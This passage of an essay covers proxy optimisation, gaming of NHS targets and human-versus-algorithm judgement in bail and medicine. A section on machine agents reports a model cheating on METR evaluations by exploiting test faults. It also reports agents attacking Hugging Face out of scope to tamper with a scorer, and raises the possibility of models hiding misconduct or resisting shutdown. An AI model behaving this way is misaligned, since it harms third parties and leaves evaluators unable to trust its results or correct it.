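The basic theorem is that once an optimiser has raised the proxy as far as it will go, every feature the proxy omits is at its lower bound. Suppose one of these features were still above its lower bound. The optimiser could lower it slightly, which would free resources without changing the proxy. It could then use those resources to increase a feature the proxy does include, so the proxy was not yet at its maximum. The optimiser doesn't need to be hostile to the features it sacrifices. A department that maximises its publication count will eventually give up originality simply because originality takes time that could go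 into another paper.

Neth's main example has two features, x for happiness and y for beauty, and neither can fall below 0. True utility is x + y. A state is feasible if 2^x + 2^y ≤ 20, so each extra unit of a feature uses up twice as much of the limit of 20 as the one before. The best feasible state has about 3.32 of each feature, for a true utility of about 6.64. If nobody can measure beauty and the optimiser maximises x alone, it ends with about 4.25 of happiness and no beauty, so true utility is only about 4.25.

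Someone who starts with 3 of each, worth 6, therefore ends up worse off. One possible route is:

| Happiness (the proxy) | Beauty | True utility |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 3 | 6 |
| 3.58 | 3 | 6.58 |
| 4 | 2 | 6 |
| 4.17 | 1 | 5.17 |
| 4.25 | 0 | 4.25 |

At first there is spare capacity, so happiness can rise without any loss of beauty. The optimiser then gives up one unit of beauty for 0.42 of happiness, another for 0.17, and the last for 0.08. The proxy improves at every step, so someone watching only the proxy would see no reason to stop.

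A second person, who starts with 2 of happiness and 2 of beauty, worth 4, ends at the same place and is slightly better off. Maximising the same measure equally hard harms the first person but helps the second. Even the second person would have done better to stop at 4 of happiness and 2 of beauty, worth 6.

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell give the example of a website that recommends content. Its designer cares about advertising revenue, the quality of users' engagement, the diversity of the content and the well-being of the community, all of which compete for users' limited attention. The designer tells the system to maximise the first two, which are easier to measure. In the simulation, true utility rises at first, levels off and then falls quickly. It eventually falls whichever two features the designer chooses, though a better pair delays the fall.

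A proxy can also fail by rewarding a step towards the goal as well as the goal itself. *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* (2025) analyses proxies of this kind, where the reward for the step is small. Suppose an agent earns 100 points for reaching the goal and 5 points for every hour it spends at the step before. Once it reaches the goal, it must wait 1,000 hours for another chance. Going on to the goal earns about 0.1 points an hour, while staying at the step earns 5, so an agent that maximises its average score will never reach the goal.

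### Compactness and Balance

The theorem shows what happens to unmentioned features, but not that the result is bad. To show that, Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell add a condition that Neth calls Compactness. It holds if, for every level of true utility, the states that are at least that good and within the cost limit form a closed and bounded set. Roughly, this means that changing the world far enough in any direction either exceeds the cost limit or makes the world worse than the chosen level.

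Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell prove that if Compactness holds, maximising any incomplete proxy will push true utility below any given level, provided some feature the proxy omits can fall low enough. If beauty in Neth's example could fall to −10, the optimiser would let it, although this would raise happiness by only another 0.07. True utility would then be about −5.7.

Neth objects that the result depends mostly on the proviso. His example satisfies Compactness, yet the person who starts with 2 of each gains, because beauty can't fall below zero. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell state the proviso, but they summarise their result as though a fixed, incomplete proxy would eventually ruin people from any starting point.

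His other objection is that Compactness can't hold if there is a limit to how bad things can get. Every state the cost limit allows is at least as good as the worst possible level of utility. Since the cost limit alone lets features fall for ever, the set of these states is unbounded, which Compactness rules out. Neth rescales the utilities in his example to lie between 0 and 1 without changing how the states are ranked. The optimiser still reaches the same poor outcome, but Compactness no longer holds, so it can't be the explanation.

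He proposes a different condition, Minimal Balance, which holds if every best feasible state has at least one unmentioned feature above its lower bound. In the example, the best world contains some beauty, so an optimiser that removes all the beauty can't reach it. This assumption is modest, but it shows only that the optimiser misses the best possible world. Optimising the proxy may still improve on the present one.

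The stronger condition, Actual Balance, holds if some unmentioned feature is above its lower bound today, and every feasible state in which that feature is at its lower bound is worse than today. Maximising the proxy will then eventually leave people worse off than when they started. The best world without beauty is worth 4.25, so Actual Balance holds for the person who starts at 6 and fails for the person who starts at 4. To apply the test, people only have to judge which states are better than others, not by how much, so someone who doubts that welfare can be scored can still use it.

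Some incomplete measures are harmless. Suppose that true utility is x + 2y, that x + y can't exceed 5, and that the proxy is y. Each unit moved from x to y loses 1 unit of utility and gains 2, so maximising y leads to the best state, x = 0 and y = 5. The proxy is harmless here because the measured feature is always worth more than what it displaces, however much of it there already is. This is probably uncommon, since the last improvement in anything tends to require giving up more than the first.

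Constraints can also make a proxy safer. If the law requires beauty to be at least 2, maximising happiness from the state worth 6 leads to another state worth 6. With a minimum of 3, the result is worth 6.58 and everyone gains. Someone has to check that beauty meets the minimum, but that is often easier than measuring it on a scale. For example, an inspector can check whether a ward has a nurse on duty at night without having to measure kindness.

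Neth also shows how to judge whether better measurement is worthwhile. Maximising happiness alone yields about 2.4 less true utility than maximising true utility directly, so it would be worth sacrificing up to that much to find out what true utility is and pursue it. He treats his results as an explanation of why value capture is often bad. The theorem concerns only the end of the process, so it doesn't show how fast an optimiser gets there. The model also leaves out uncertainty and people who respond strategically, both of which matter a great deal in a hospital.

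### Ways to avoid proxy failure

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell suggest changing the proxy as conditions change. They define a feature's sensitivity as, roughly, the true utility gained by putting slightly more resources into it. With 4 of happiness and 2 of beauty, a little more happiness takes four times the resources of the same amount of beauty, so beauty is four times as sensitive and should become the new target. If the optimiser wastes nothing and people keep switching the proxy to the most sensitive features, each short round of optimisation increases true utility. With further assumptions, including that each round leaves features outside the proxy unchanged, a version of this procedure reaches the best state.

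Neth replies that this requires people to measure every feature and true utility, and if they could do that, they wouldn't have needed a proxy. Another answer, from decision theory, is that an agent only needs consistent preferences, because anyone who has them is already maximising some utility function. Neth is unconvinced by this too, because a machine could consistently pursue something terrible.

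His own suggestion, which he calls chill optimisation, is less ambitious. People choose the best proxy they can find and pursue it until things start to get worse. Then they stop, look for a better proxy, and try again. They only need to know whether true utility is rising or falling. This may not lead to the best state, or even to an improvement, since the first step may do harm. But it avoids the long decline shown at the bottom of the table.

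It works only if people check often enough. Someone who checks at every row of the table will see utility drop from 6.58 to 6 and can stop while it is no lower than at the start. If the optimiser runs all the way through between two checks, she will first notice a problem when utility has fallen to 4.25. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell likewise require that the robot not change the world too quickly for people to react.

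Neth acknowledges further difficulties. The damage may appear years later, or have another cause, such as a natural disaster. An institution may be legally bound to keep pursuing a failing target. An AI system might resist being switched off, although he thinks solving that problem is easier than building a perfect proxy.

### Targets and terror in the English health service

England has tried both weak and strong targets. The weak ones were in *Health of the Nation*, a 1992 government strategy for reducing heart disease, cancer and other causes of illness. An independent evaluation, cited in *Learning From the European Experience of Using Targets to Improve Population Health*, found that the strategy had a negligible effect on local policy by 1997. Local managers were more worried about waiting times and budgets, so they had little reason to follow the strategy or to game it.

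The next government applied more pressure. From 2001 to 2005, every organisation in the National Health Service (NHS) received a public rating of zero to three stars (Bevan and Hood, 2006, *Have targets improved performance in the English NHS?*). Each rating condensed about 50 kinds of targets into one score, with a few key targets counting most (Bevan and Hood, 2006, *What's Measured Is What Matters*). Managers with poor scores risked public shame and dismissal. Bevan and Hood call this "targets and terror" and compare it to Soviet planning.

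They identify two assumptions behind it, that what the government measures can stand for the whole of performance and that gaming will stay within tolerable limits. A few indicators can be read directly, like dials. Most are more like tin openers, which open up a problem for investigation but don't supply the answer. Some important things have no usable data, and these correspond to Neth's unmentioned features.

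Soviet managers had three ways of gaming a target, which Bevan and Hood use as a guide to what might happen in hospitals:

- Ratchet effects arise when planners base next year's target on this year's results. A manager who could easily exceed the target holds back, so as not to face a harder one.
- Threshold effects arise when everyone has the same target. Those who are already doing better have a reason to let their performance slip towards it.
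- Output distortions arise when managers meet the target by neglecting what it leaves out, such as quality.

A planner who tries to reduce one of these effects can make another worse. Basing each hospital's target on its own record reduces threshold effects but encourages ratchet effects, and a uniform national target does the reverse.

Only output distortion closely resembles the theorem, because Neth's optimiser actually raises the proxy. A manager may be able to raise the *reported* figure without improving anything. During the 2005 election campaign, a voter told Prime Minister Tony Blair about the target for family doctors to see patients within 48 hours. In many places, practices met the target on paper by no longer letting patients book more than 48 hours ahead, even those who would have been happy to wait until the following week.

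Bevan and Hood think the amount of gaming depends on opportunity and motive. Some providers will report their own failures, and some will try honestly to do well without volunteering bad news. Others share the government's goals but will game a target if they have a reason to, and a few will falsify data to hide what they are doing. A provider who sees gamers rewarded may learn to join them. To the government, a met target could therefore mean that all is well, that something unmeasured has suffered, that staff have missed the point of the target, or that somebody has manipulated the data.

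New Zealand's target for shorter stays in emergency departments suggests that these problems grow over time. *Gaming New Zealand’s Emergency Department Target* reports that hospitals gamed the target and got better at it the longer it was in place. Senior managers' strategies may have mattered much more than the morals of individual clinicians. Neth's result also concerns the long run, but there the harm arises because the optimiser runs out of harmless ways to raise the proxy, not because it becomes more skilled at gaming.

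### Ambulances and waiting lists

England's ambulance services had to reach 75% of category A calls, those that might be immediately life-threatening, within 8 minutes. According to *Hitting and missing targets by ambulance services for emergency calls*, a service that fell far short of a key target received six penalty points, enough on their own to reduce its rating to zero stars. The ratings included no 8-minute target for less urgent calls.

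Under a threshold of this kind, only some improvements count. Suppose a service reaches 70 of its 100 category A patients in time. It can meet the target by reaching five more in 8 minutes instead of 9, which saves 5 minutes in total. If it reaches five others in 9 minutes instead of 13, it saves 20 minutes but gets no closer to the target.

Some services also altered their records. Bevan and Hood report clusters of response times just under 8 minutes, which suggest that staff had "corrected" slower ones. Services also differed in when they started the clock and which calls they put in category A. Scotland, Wales and Northern Ireland had the same 8-minute target but no star ratings, and only England met it. Altered records may account for part of that gap, but the threat of public failure probably also changed how managers ran their services.

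The evidence on hospital waiting times is better, and more favourable to targets. In 2000 some patients had been waiting about 18 months for admission, and the government promised to cut the maximum to 6 months by the end of 2005. *Space, place and (waiting) time* reports that waits fell but hospitals treated few extra patients. They met the targets partly by treating the patients who had waited longest before others with more urgent needs. A hospital that performs no more operations than before can shorten one patient's wait only by lengthening another's or by removing somebody from the list.

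In *Incentives and Targets in Hospital Care* (2010), the economist Carol Propper and her colleagues tested whether the gains were real. They compared England with Scotland, which had a similar tax-funded health service but did not put its managers under the same pressure. Their method, difference in differences, compares changes instead of levels. As an invented example, suppose the share of patients with long waits fell from 30% to 10% in England and from 30% to 25% in Scotland. England improved by 20 percentage points and Scotland by 5, so the estimated effect of the targets is 15 points. This estimate depends on the assumption that, without targets, waits in the two countries would have changed in the same way.

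Propper and her colleagues found that the targets reduced waiting times. They also compared English hospitals under different amounts of pressure, looking for the harm that critics expected. They found no sign that hospitals had diverted effort from less closely monitored work or that patients left hospital in worse health.

These findings suggest that targets did not simply wreck care, but targets may still have distorted some priorities. A patient whose urgent operation came three weeks late might leave hospital in the same condition as she would have otherwise, but after three more weeks of pain. Researchers also need data to detect neglect, and the aspects of care most at risk are those on which nobody has data.

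Neth's distinction between the two starting points may explain why the waiting targets did well. A service with waits of 18 months was doing badly on the measure that mattered to many patients, so it had room to improve before serious trade-offs began. Doctors also continued to treat emergencies, and most would not go below their professional standards. In the model's terms, those standards kept the unmeasured features well above zero. But the ratings lasted only five years, so they provide little evidence of what another decade of the same pressure would have done.

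### Machine agents and the score

An AI agent has no professional standards in this sense unless its developers manage to train them in. Developers often train agents by rewarding a score, and other people then use scores to judge what the agents can do.

METR (2026), a research organisation that tests AI systems, encountered the problem in June when it evaluated OpenAI's model GPT-5.6 Sol. It was trying to estimate the model's time horizon, which is the length of task, in the time a skilled person would take, that the model completes half the time. On METR's software tasks, the detected rate of cheating was higher than for any public model the organisation had tested with the same set-up. By cheating it means exploiting faults in the test or using forbidden methods, for example to get hold of hidden answers. The estimate depended almost entirely on how the evaluators treated these attempts:

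| How a cheating attempt counts | Estimated time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| As a failure (METR's usual practice) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Not at all | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| As a success | More than 270 hours | Outside the range the tasks can measure reliably |

An invented example shows how the same behaviour can produce such different results. Of ten long tasks, a model solves three honestly, cheats on four and fails three. Its success rate is 30% if cheating counts as failure, 50% if the evaluators discard the four tasks, and 70% if cheating counts as success. METR considers none of its own three estimates robust. Even the lowest could be too high if some cheating went unnoticed.

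METR found the cheating because it looked at how the model reached its answers. An employer who paid by the score, or a developer who trained on it, would have rewarded the cheating along with the honest work. OpenAI had to approve METR's account before publication, although METR says this did not change its conclusions.

METR took some reassurance from the result. The misbehaviour was fairly overt, and OpenAI had detected and shared similar incidents, so its monitoring was probably good enough to catch worse tendencies too. METR might become more concerned if future models showed far fewer signs of misconduct, because they might have learned to avoid detection. METR would then be in the same position as the ministry in Bevan and Hood's account, which can't tell from a good report whether the service is good. This is also a problem for chill optimisation, because people can't stop when things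 get worse if the optimiser has learned to hide it.

The Hugging Face incident in July 2026 did real harm outside the test. Three investigators spent a total of six days at OpenAI for METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026). Greenblatt (2026), one of the three, says agents most often said they joined the attack to learn how the test's scorer worked so that they could trick or tamper with it. The score was meant to measure skill at finding security flaws, but the agents had turned their attention to the scoring itself.

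In Neth's terms, the security of other people's computers was an unmentioned feature, because damaging it did not lower the score. At least one agent recognised, in the log quoted earlier, that the attack was out of scope. Optimisers in the model cannot go below a lower bound, but an instruction acts as a lower bound only if something enforces it.

One incident is weak evidence for a broad generalisation. Most of the activity came from an internal model that the investigators describe as highly persistent, and agents' written reasoning may not show what caused their behaviour. Still, the incident resembles the failures that Christiano predicted from systems trained on measurable goals, and it happened within days.

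### Acemoglu's argument for narrower systems

Discussing these events in *Distorted intelligence at the AI frontier*, the economist Daron Acemoglu (2026) sees no compelling evidence that better-trained and better-monitored models would escape human control. He thinks companies are producing "distorted intelligence" by training models to do well on imperfect measures, such as users' approval, benchmark results and the completion of simple tasks. He compares the result to a car with an impressive engine but steering and brakes that don't work.

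Companies train one large model for coding, then legal work, then advanced mathematics, and each round adjusts the whole model. Acemoglu suspects that each round overfits, or adapts the model too closely to a particular measure, and that this distorts its behaviour elsewhere in ways nobody can foresee. He admits that the models are too complex and opaque for anyone to be sure. He therefore recommends simpler metrics and systems confined to narrow fields, with measures calibrated to each.

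The advice to simplify metrics is the weaker half. A simpler metric may have fewer loopholes, but it usually leaves out more features, and by the theorem an optimiser sacrifices the features left out. The ambulance target was very simple, and staff still found ways round it. Simplifying helps most against false reporting, because an outsider can check a plain count more easily than an index of 50 indicators. It helps less, and may do harm, when the danger is neglect of whatever the metric leaves out.

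Confining systems to narrow fields is more promising. A program that can only draft contracts can't sacrifice much outside contract law, whatever measure it maximises. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell consider a similar solution, in which the robot must leave unchanged every feature that the proxy omits, so that any gain in the proxy is a real gain. They regard this as very hard to enforce on a general-purpose robot, which might affect almost anything. It is easier to enforce on a system that has few ways to act.

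Limiting a system to one field does less to prevent it from neglecting what its measure leaves out within that field. A legal program scored on contracts completed might write agreements that are quick to sign but expensive to dispute. The agents that attacked Hugging Face were also working on a narrow task with a well-defined measure. Acemoglu could reply that they ran on a general model, already distorted by earlier training. But a system trained only to find security flaws would also know how to break into a company, so its access would matter more than the breadth of its training.

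Acemoglu offers his account of overfitting as a suspicion and reports no experiment. Developers could test it by training one copy of a model for a single field and another for several, using the same measures, and comparing how often each cheats in the field they share. If the specialised model cheated just as often, the measure would be the more likely cause, and splitting general models into specialised ones would achieve less than he hopes.

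### When people can safely push a measure

Maximising a measure is safest when things are so bad that it would be an improvement even if everything else were neglected. It becomes riskier as things improve. The person who starts with 2 of happiness and 2 of beauty can maximise happiness without ending up worse off. Once she has reached 4 of happiness and 2 of beauty, worth 6, further maximising will leave her 1.75 worse off. A target that made sense when patients waited 18 months might therefore do harm when they wait 3, even though the staff are just as honest. A government that sets a target for an emergency should also set a date for reconsidering it.

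In less desperate situations, people need to set a minimum for whatever the measure leaves out, and enforce it in a way the optimiser can't bypass. The manager who lets a machine agent raise the clinic's score could have the booking software reject any visit shorter than 20 minutes, which would protect patients better than merely telling the agent not to shorten visits.

She also needs evidence that doesn't come from the score. A colleague who never sees the score could phone 20 patients a week and ask whether the doctor had dealt with their problem. If the answers get worse, the manager can pause the agent and find out why. This works only if the agent can't choose which patients are called or change their answers, and doesn't rearrange three months of appointments before the first call.

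Some harm takes much longer to show. A school may not learn for ten years that its pupils passed their tests but lost interest in the subject, and by then it will have taught many more in the same way. Frequent checks, such as weekly telephone calls, would not have caught this. When the important effects are this slow, the school would probably do better to treat a falling score as a reason to visit the classroom than to pay anyone for a rising one.

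## Do machines decide better than people, and does oversight preserve judgement?

A school that sends someone to observe classrooms instead of paying teachers for test scores has to trust the observer's judgement, just as an office that asks an official to check a machine's recommendations has to trust the official's. Researchers have compared experts with formulas for more than seventy years, and more recently they have studied what happens when a person can overrule an algorithm.

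### Meehl and the broken leg

Paul Meehl, a psychologist who also treated patients, asked in *Clinical versus Statistical Prediction* (1954) whether an expert or a formula makes better use of the same facts. Grove and Meehl (1996) define the two methods in *Comparative Efficiency of Informal (Subjective, Impressionistic) and Formal (Mechanical, Algorithmic) Prediction Procedures*. In clinical prediction, someone thinks the facts over informally and perhaps talks to colleagues, while in mechanical prediction a fixed procedure, such as an equation, combines them. The facts can include an interviewer's impressions, so the dispute is about how to combine information, not who should collect it.

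Meehl found about 20 studies that compared experts' predictions with a formula's, on questions such as which students would do well at college and which prisoners would break parole. The formula did at least as well as the experts in all but one. Grove, Zald and colleagues, in *Clinical versus mechanical prediction* (2000), pooled 136 studies of health and behaviour and found mechanical prediction about 10% more accurate on average than the experts. It was substantially better in 33 to 47% of the studies, depending on the analysis, and substantially worse in 6 to 16%. The remaining studies found little difference.

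More experienced experts did no better against the formulas than less experienced ones. Experts also did worse relative to the formulas when the facts included an interview, although defenders of judgement would expect an interview to reveal what a form leaves out. People seem to be good at noticing things and less good at judging how much each one should count. An interviewer might therefore do best to rate what she sees and let a formula add up the ratings.

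Meehl described one kind of case in which a person should overrule a formula. Suppose a formula correctly gives a professor a 90% chance of going to the cinema tonight, but he has just broken his leg. Broken legs are too rare for the formula to include, and anyone who knows about this one should ignore the prediction. But people find such exceptions too often. Suppose a formula gets 90 of 100 yes-or-no predictions right, and someone reverses 20 of the 100, including 4 of the 10 wrong ones. She corrects 4 errors and introduces 16, so accuracy falls from 90% to 78%. Overruling such predictions improves accuracy only if more than half of the reversals are right.

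In a well-known experiment, people without expertise predicted reoffending about as accurately as an algorithm. Julia Dressel and Hany Farid recruited 400 people online and showed each of them 50 short descriptions of real defendants. The participants' predictions of who would commit another crime within two years were 62% accurate, against 65% for COMPAS, a commercial tool that some American courts use. *The limits of human predictions of recidivism* repeated the experiment and found nearly the same result under similar conditions. But the algorithms were more accurate than people when participants were not told after each answer whether they were right, and when the descriptions contained more facts. Judges seldom get immediate feedback, so the results under these harder conditions are a better guide to a court.

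### Bail in New York

After an arrest, an American judge usually decides whether the defendant goes home or waits for trial in jail. The decision is supposed to depend on what the defendant would do if released, which makes it a good test of prediction. *Human Decisions and Machine Predictions* (Kleinberg, Lakkaraju and colleagues, 2018) used records of about 758,000 defendants arrested in New York City between 2008 and 2013. Judges had released a little under three-quarters of them, and about 15% of those released missed a court date.

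The researchers trained an algorithm on defendants' charges, criminal records and ages, then tested it on cases it had not seen. Judges had released nearly half of the 1% of defendants whom the algorithm rated riskiest, and 56% of those released then failed to appear in court.

This does not yet show that the algorithm would make better decisions, because nobody knows what jailed defendants would have done if released. A judge may have seen a man threaten a witness in the courtroom and jailed him even though he looked harmless on paper. If the researchers assumed he would have behaved like other men with the same record, they would give the algorithm undeserved credit for releasing him.

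Kleinberg and colleagues avoided part of the problem by comparing lenient and strict judges, who see similar defendants because cases reach them more or less by chance. In an invented example, a lenient judge releases 900 of 1,000 defendants and 135 of them miss court, while a strict judge releases 800 of another 1,000 and 108 miss court. If the algorithm picks 100 of the lenient judge's 900 to jail, and 50 of those 100 had missed court, 85 absences remain among 800 people, against 108 for the strict judge. This doesn't require guessing how jailed defendants would have behaved, because all 900 had been released.

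That method can only simulate making a lenient judge stricter. To estimate what would happen if the algorithm ranked every defendant in the city, Kleinberg and colleagues had to fill in outcomes for defendants whom judges had jailed. They based these on similar defendants who had been released, then checked how much of the gain would remain if the jailed defendants were riskier than their records suggested. In their simulation, the city could cut crime by up to 24.7% without jailing more people, or jail up to 41.9% fewer people without more crime. At those upper limits, a group with 260 people in jail and 111 missed court dates would have about 27 fewer missed dates or about 109 fewer people in jail.

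"Crime" in the headline figures means failure to appear, because New York law required judges to consider only the risk of flight. "Better" therefore means better at ranking people by that risk. A woman who missed court because her child was ill counts the same as a man who fled the state, although a text message might have brought her back. The calculation also treats a night in jail as equally bad for everyone, whether or not they lose a job because of it.

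Kleinberg and colleagues anticipated some of this. They found that the city could reduce every category of crime, including violent crime, while also reducing racial disparities. Those checks are reassuring about recorded harms, but they cannot cover what nobody recorded, such as a judge's reasons for mercy. The records of new arrests also depend on where the police patrol.

A later analysis made more allowance for aims and information that researchers can't see. Ashesh Rambachan estimated that at least 20% of New York City judges make systematic mistakes in predicting misconduct, Courthouse News reports. The true share may be much higher, but this is a more modest claim than saying that judges in general are bad at the job.

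### The judges who beat the algorithm

Courts that use risk-scoring algorithms normally leave the decision to the judge, in the hope that the judge will know relevant facts that the algorithm lacks. Angelova, Dobbie and Yang (2023), in *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion*, tested this in a large mid-Atlantic city, using cases from 2016 to early 2020. Judges there saw risk scores from 1 to 6 and a recommendation. They overrode the recommendation in 18% of cases, including more than half of those in which the algorithm recommended detention.

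A judge who releases more people will see more misconduct even if her predictions are excellent. Angelova and colleagues therefore compared each judge with what the algorithm would have achieved at her own release rate, again relying on the near-random assignment of cases. If a judge releases 850 of 1,000 defendants and 136 miss court or are arrested again, while the 850 whom the algorithm rates safest would have produced 116 such failures, her leniency can't explain the difference. (The numbers are invented, but they match the average gap of 2.4 percentage points.)

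By this test, 90% of the judges did worse than the algorithm when they overrode it, and nearly 70% of all the judges did no better than if they had chosen their overrides at random. The 10% who beat the algorithm also had smaller racial gaps in release between equally risky defendants. About 5% of judges beat a more sophisticated algorithm.

The better judges resembled their colleagues in age, politics and experience, though fewer had worked in law enforcement. They overrode the algorithm about as often, and for defendants whose recorded characteristics were similar, but they seem to have made better use of facts the algorithm lacked. In a survey, they gave more weight to mental health, substance abuse and money, while the other judges gave more weight to demographic factors such as race. The weaker judges were also reluctant to release people who had no telephone number or an out-of-state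 address, neither of which predicted much. They were more likely to detain low-risk defendants after hearing that someone else had been arrested for a violent crime while on release, an example of the noise that Kahneman, Sibony and Sunstein criticise.

Some of the better judges' advantage may have come from helping defendants stay out of trouble rather than from predicting who would. These judges set cash bail less often and were about 9 percentage points more likely to require treatment or other conditions related to drugs and alcohol. A formula that ranks people by risk can't give that help, so this would be a stronger point for judgement than accurate prediction.

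The city's judges usually decided from the written report before the hearing, which took place by video and generally lasted less than five minutes. They typically asked the defendant no questions. The results are therefore strong evidence against letting hurried judges override an algorithm whenever they like, but weaker evidence about judges who have half an hour and talk to the defendant.

### A trial in Wisconsin

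A randomised trial in Dane County, Wisconsin, reported in *Does AI help humans make better decisions?* (Ben-Michael, Greiner and colleagues, 2025), was less favourable to the algorithm. The judge had to choose between requiring cash bail and releasing the defendant on a signature. In some cases, chosen at random, the court showed the judge a risk assessment and its recommendation, and in the others it withheld them.

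The judge disagreed with the recommendation in just over 30% of cases, usually because the recommendation was harsher. Seeing the recommendation raised the judge's agreement with it by 5.6 percentage points but did not change the share of wrong decisions. Following it automatically would have led to worse decisions than the judge's, mainly by requiring cash from more people who would not have offended.

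This seems to contradict Angelova and colleagues, but the two studies measure different things. In Wisconsin the researchers tested the recommendation at the cutoff the county had set, whereas Angelova and colleagues held the release rate fixed and tested only the ranking. Take 100 defendants, of whom 20 would offend:

| | Asked for bail | Needless demands for bail | Offenders missed | Total errors |
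|---|---|---|---|---|
| Judge | 20 | 12 | 12 | 24 |
| Algorithm with a harsh cutoff | 40 | 26 | 6 | 32 |
| Same algorithm, asking as few people as the judge | 20 | 10 | 10 | 20 |

In this invented example, the algorithm ranks people better than the judge does but makes more mistakes as the county uses it. If missing an offender is three times as bad as demanding bail needlessly, however, the harsh algorithm does better than the judge, with a weighted error score of 44 compared with 48.

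The trial covers one county and a simple scoring tool, and the analysis uses interim data. But it is the only one of these bail studies to randomise who saw the advice, and it is good evidence that advice that looks sound on paper may not improve decisions. James Greiner, one of its authors, told the Harvard Gazette (2024) that people who fear AI should perhaps fear unguided human decisions more, but the Dane County results don't support that.

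### Language models and professionals

Ben-Michael and colleagues also tried replacing the judge with a language model, and it too did worse. Other comparisons from 2025 gave different results, partly because they used different standards.

In *Judge AI* (2025), the legal scholars Eric Posner and Shivam Saran gave OpenAI's GPT-4o a war-crimes appeal that 31 US federal judges had decided in an earlier experiment. The materials varied in how sympathetic the defendant seemed and in whether precedent supported the lower court. The model followed precedent regardless of how sympathetic the defendant seemed, while the judges did roughly the opposite. Whether someone prefers the model's decisions or the judges' will depend on whether they think judges should just apply the rules or should also notice when the rules produce a cruel result, and a larger experiment would not settle that disagreement.

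Medical diagnoses are easier to judge because they can be shown to be right or wrong. *Sequential Diagnosis with Language Models* (2025), a paper by Microsoft researchers, reported that their system solved about 80% of a set of difficult published cases by asking questions and ordering tests before giving a diagnosis. Experienced doctors averaged 20%, but they had to work without colleagues, books or search engines, and the company was testing its own system. A journal had also picked the cases because they were hard, so the results reveal little about whether the system would avoid unnecessary tests or treatment for a patient with an ordinary cough.

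Developers have released stronger models since, so the scores are probably out of date, but choosing a standard is still difficult. These systems look strongest in cases where someone can check the answer later, which was also true of Meehl's formulas.

### Automation bias and self-protection

If machines often predict better, a person's main contribution is to catch the cases where the machine is wrong. Automation bias, the tendency to trust a machine's advice or its lack of a warning without enough checking, makes this harder. In a 1999 experiment by the psychologist Linda Skitka and her colleagues, students in a simulated cockpit who had a usually reliable computer aid missed more of the events it failed to flag than students who had only the instruments. Some also followed the aid's wrong advice when the instruments contradicted it.

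Lack of time makes this worse. Suppose an official has to review 60 benefit claims in a seven-hour day. That gives her seven minutes for each, but reading a file properly takes 20, so she can read only 21 of them properly. If the machine is wrong about one claim in 100, she will receive about three wrong decisions a week and will probably miss two of them unless something flags them. Most of the decisions she checks carefully will turn out to be right, which gives her little encouragement to keep checking.

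The judges in the override study often rejected good advice, which is a different fault. A reviewer can have both faults if she approves most recommendations without checking them and overrides others on a hunch.

A judge may also follow advice she doubts. Albright, in *The Hidden Effects of Algorithmic Recommendations*, compared bail cases in Kentucky in which judges did and did not receive a recommendation. In borderline cases, a lenient recommendation increased lenient decisions by 30 to 40%. Albright suggests that the recommendation made mistakes less damaging to the judge, who could share the blame if a released defendant committed a crime. Porter saw something similar in the US Army Corps of Engineers, where a rule protected officials from their critics.

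Public scrutiny does not necessarily help. *Algorithmic Recommendations When the Stakes Are High* (Angelova, Dobbie and Yang, 2024) reports that elected judges became much more likely to follow advice to detain high-risk defendants just before an election, then soon returned to normal. Defendants' misconduct hardly changed. Tracking override rates, as RAND proposes, would have shown the change in the judges' behaviour but not that they were worried about keeping their jobs.

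### Colonoscopy in Poland

A competent reviewer may lose skill over time. During a colonoscopy, a doctor looks for adenomas, growths in the bowel that can become cancerous, and AI software can mark suspicious spots on the screen. Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues (2025) asked whether regularly using such software changes how well doctors perform without it.

Researchers compared colonoscopies done without AI at four Polish centres before and after the centres introduced it, using 1,443 procedures from September 2021 to March 2022. Doctors found at least one adenoma in 28.4% of patients (226 of 795) before the introduction and 22.4% (145 of 648) afterwards. HMP Global Learning Network gives a 95% confidence interval for the drop of 1.6 to 10.5 percentage points, so the effect could be small or large. The doctors were experienced, and each had done more than 2,000 colonoscopies. Budzyń and Romańczyk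 told GI & Hepatology News that detection fell in several centres and among most of the doctors.

Romańczyk attributed part of the fall to overreliance on the software, but Rogelberg (2025), reporting for Fortune, notes that this was speculation. The study compared different patients at different times and had no comparison centres without AI, so the fall might have happened without it. The fall remained after adjusting for patients' age and sex, but other things may have changed. The centres were also busier in the second period, with 1,382 colonoscopies, including those done with AI, against 795 in the first, so tiredness or haste may have contributed.

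Another result makes the loss-of-skill explanation less certain. In the second period, doctors using the software found adenomas in 25.3% of patients, compared with 28.4% earlier, without it. If the software helps, as earlier trials found, something other than lost skill probably also lowered detection.

The study is still a serious warning, because it followed working doctors and measured something that matters to patients. But it covers only about three months of exposure, and it can't show whether the skill would come back with practice. A trial that gave AI to randomly chosen centres, then tested all the doctors without it, would be much more convincing.

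### Green's objection to human oversight

Ben Green, who studies the use of algorithms in government, thinks that human oversight often makes matters worse. In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022), he examined 41 policies and argued that people can't reliably do what the policies expect of them, such as spotting wrong predictions. He also argued that the promise of oversight makes it easier for governments to adopt faulty or controversial systems. When something goes wrong, the official overseeing the system is blamed instead of the agency that bought it or the company that sold it.

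Green would reverse the burden of proof. Before using an algorithm, an agency would have to justify using one for that decision at all and produce evidence that the planned oversight works. The public or its representatives would review both before the agency went ahead.

Evidence from courts since then largely supports his first criticism. Most judges in the override study made the algorithm's results worse, and the judge in Dane County was no more accurate with algorithmic help. But the 10% who beat the algorithm show that useful oversight is possible. An earlier case from child protection shows this too. Maria De-Arteaga and colleagues reported in 2020 that a technical fault in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, had produced some wrong risk scores for staff who screened calls about children. The staff did not know about the fault, but they were less likely to follow the recommendation when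 the score was wrong. They could read the details of the call and look up the family's history, so they had their own grounds for doubt.

His second criticism is harder to test, because nobody can observe whether an agency would have rejected a system if it could not have promised human oversight. The bail studies don't address this. The criticism is plausible, and some of the benefit systems that failed had officials nominally in charge, but for now it rests more on argument and individual cases than on measurement.

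### What European law requires

Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the European Union's main privacy law, gives people the right not to be subject to a decision based *solely* on automated processing if it affects them legally or in a similarly significant way. The exceptions are when a contract requires such a decision, a law authorises it or the person explicitly consents. Under the contract and consent exceptions, the person can still demand human intervention, give their view and contest the decision.

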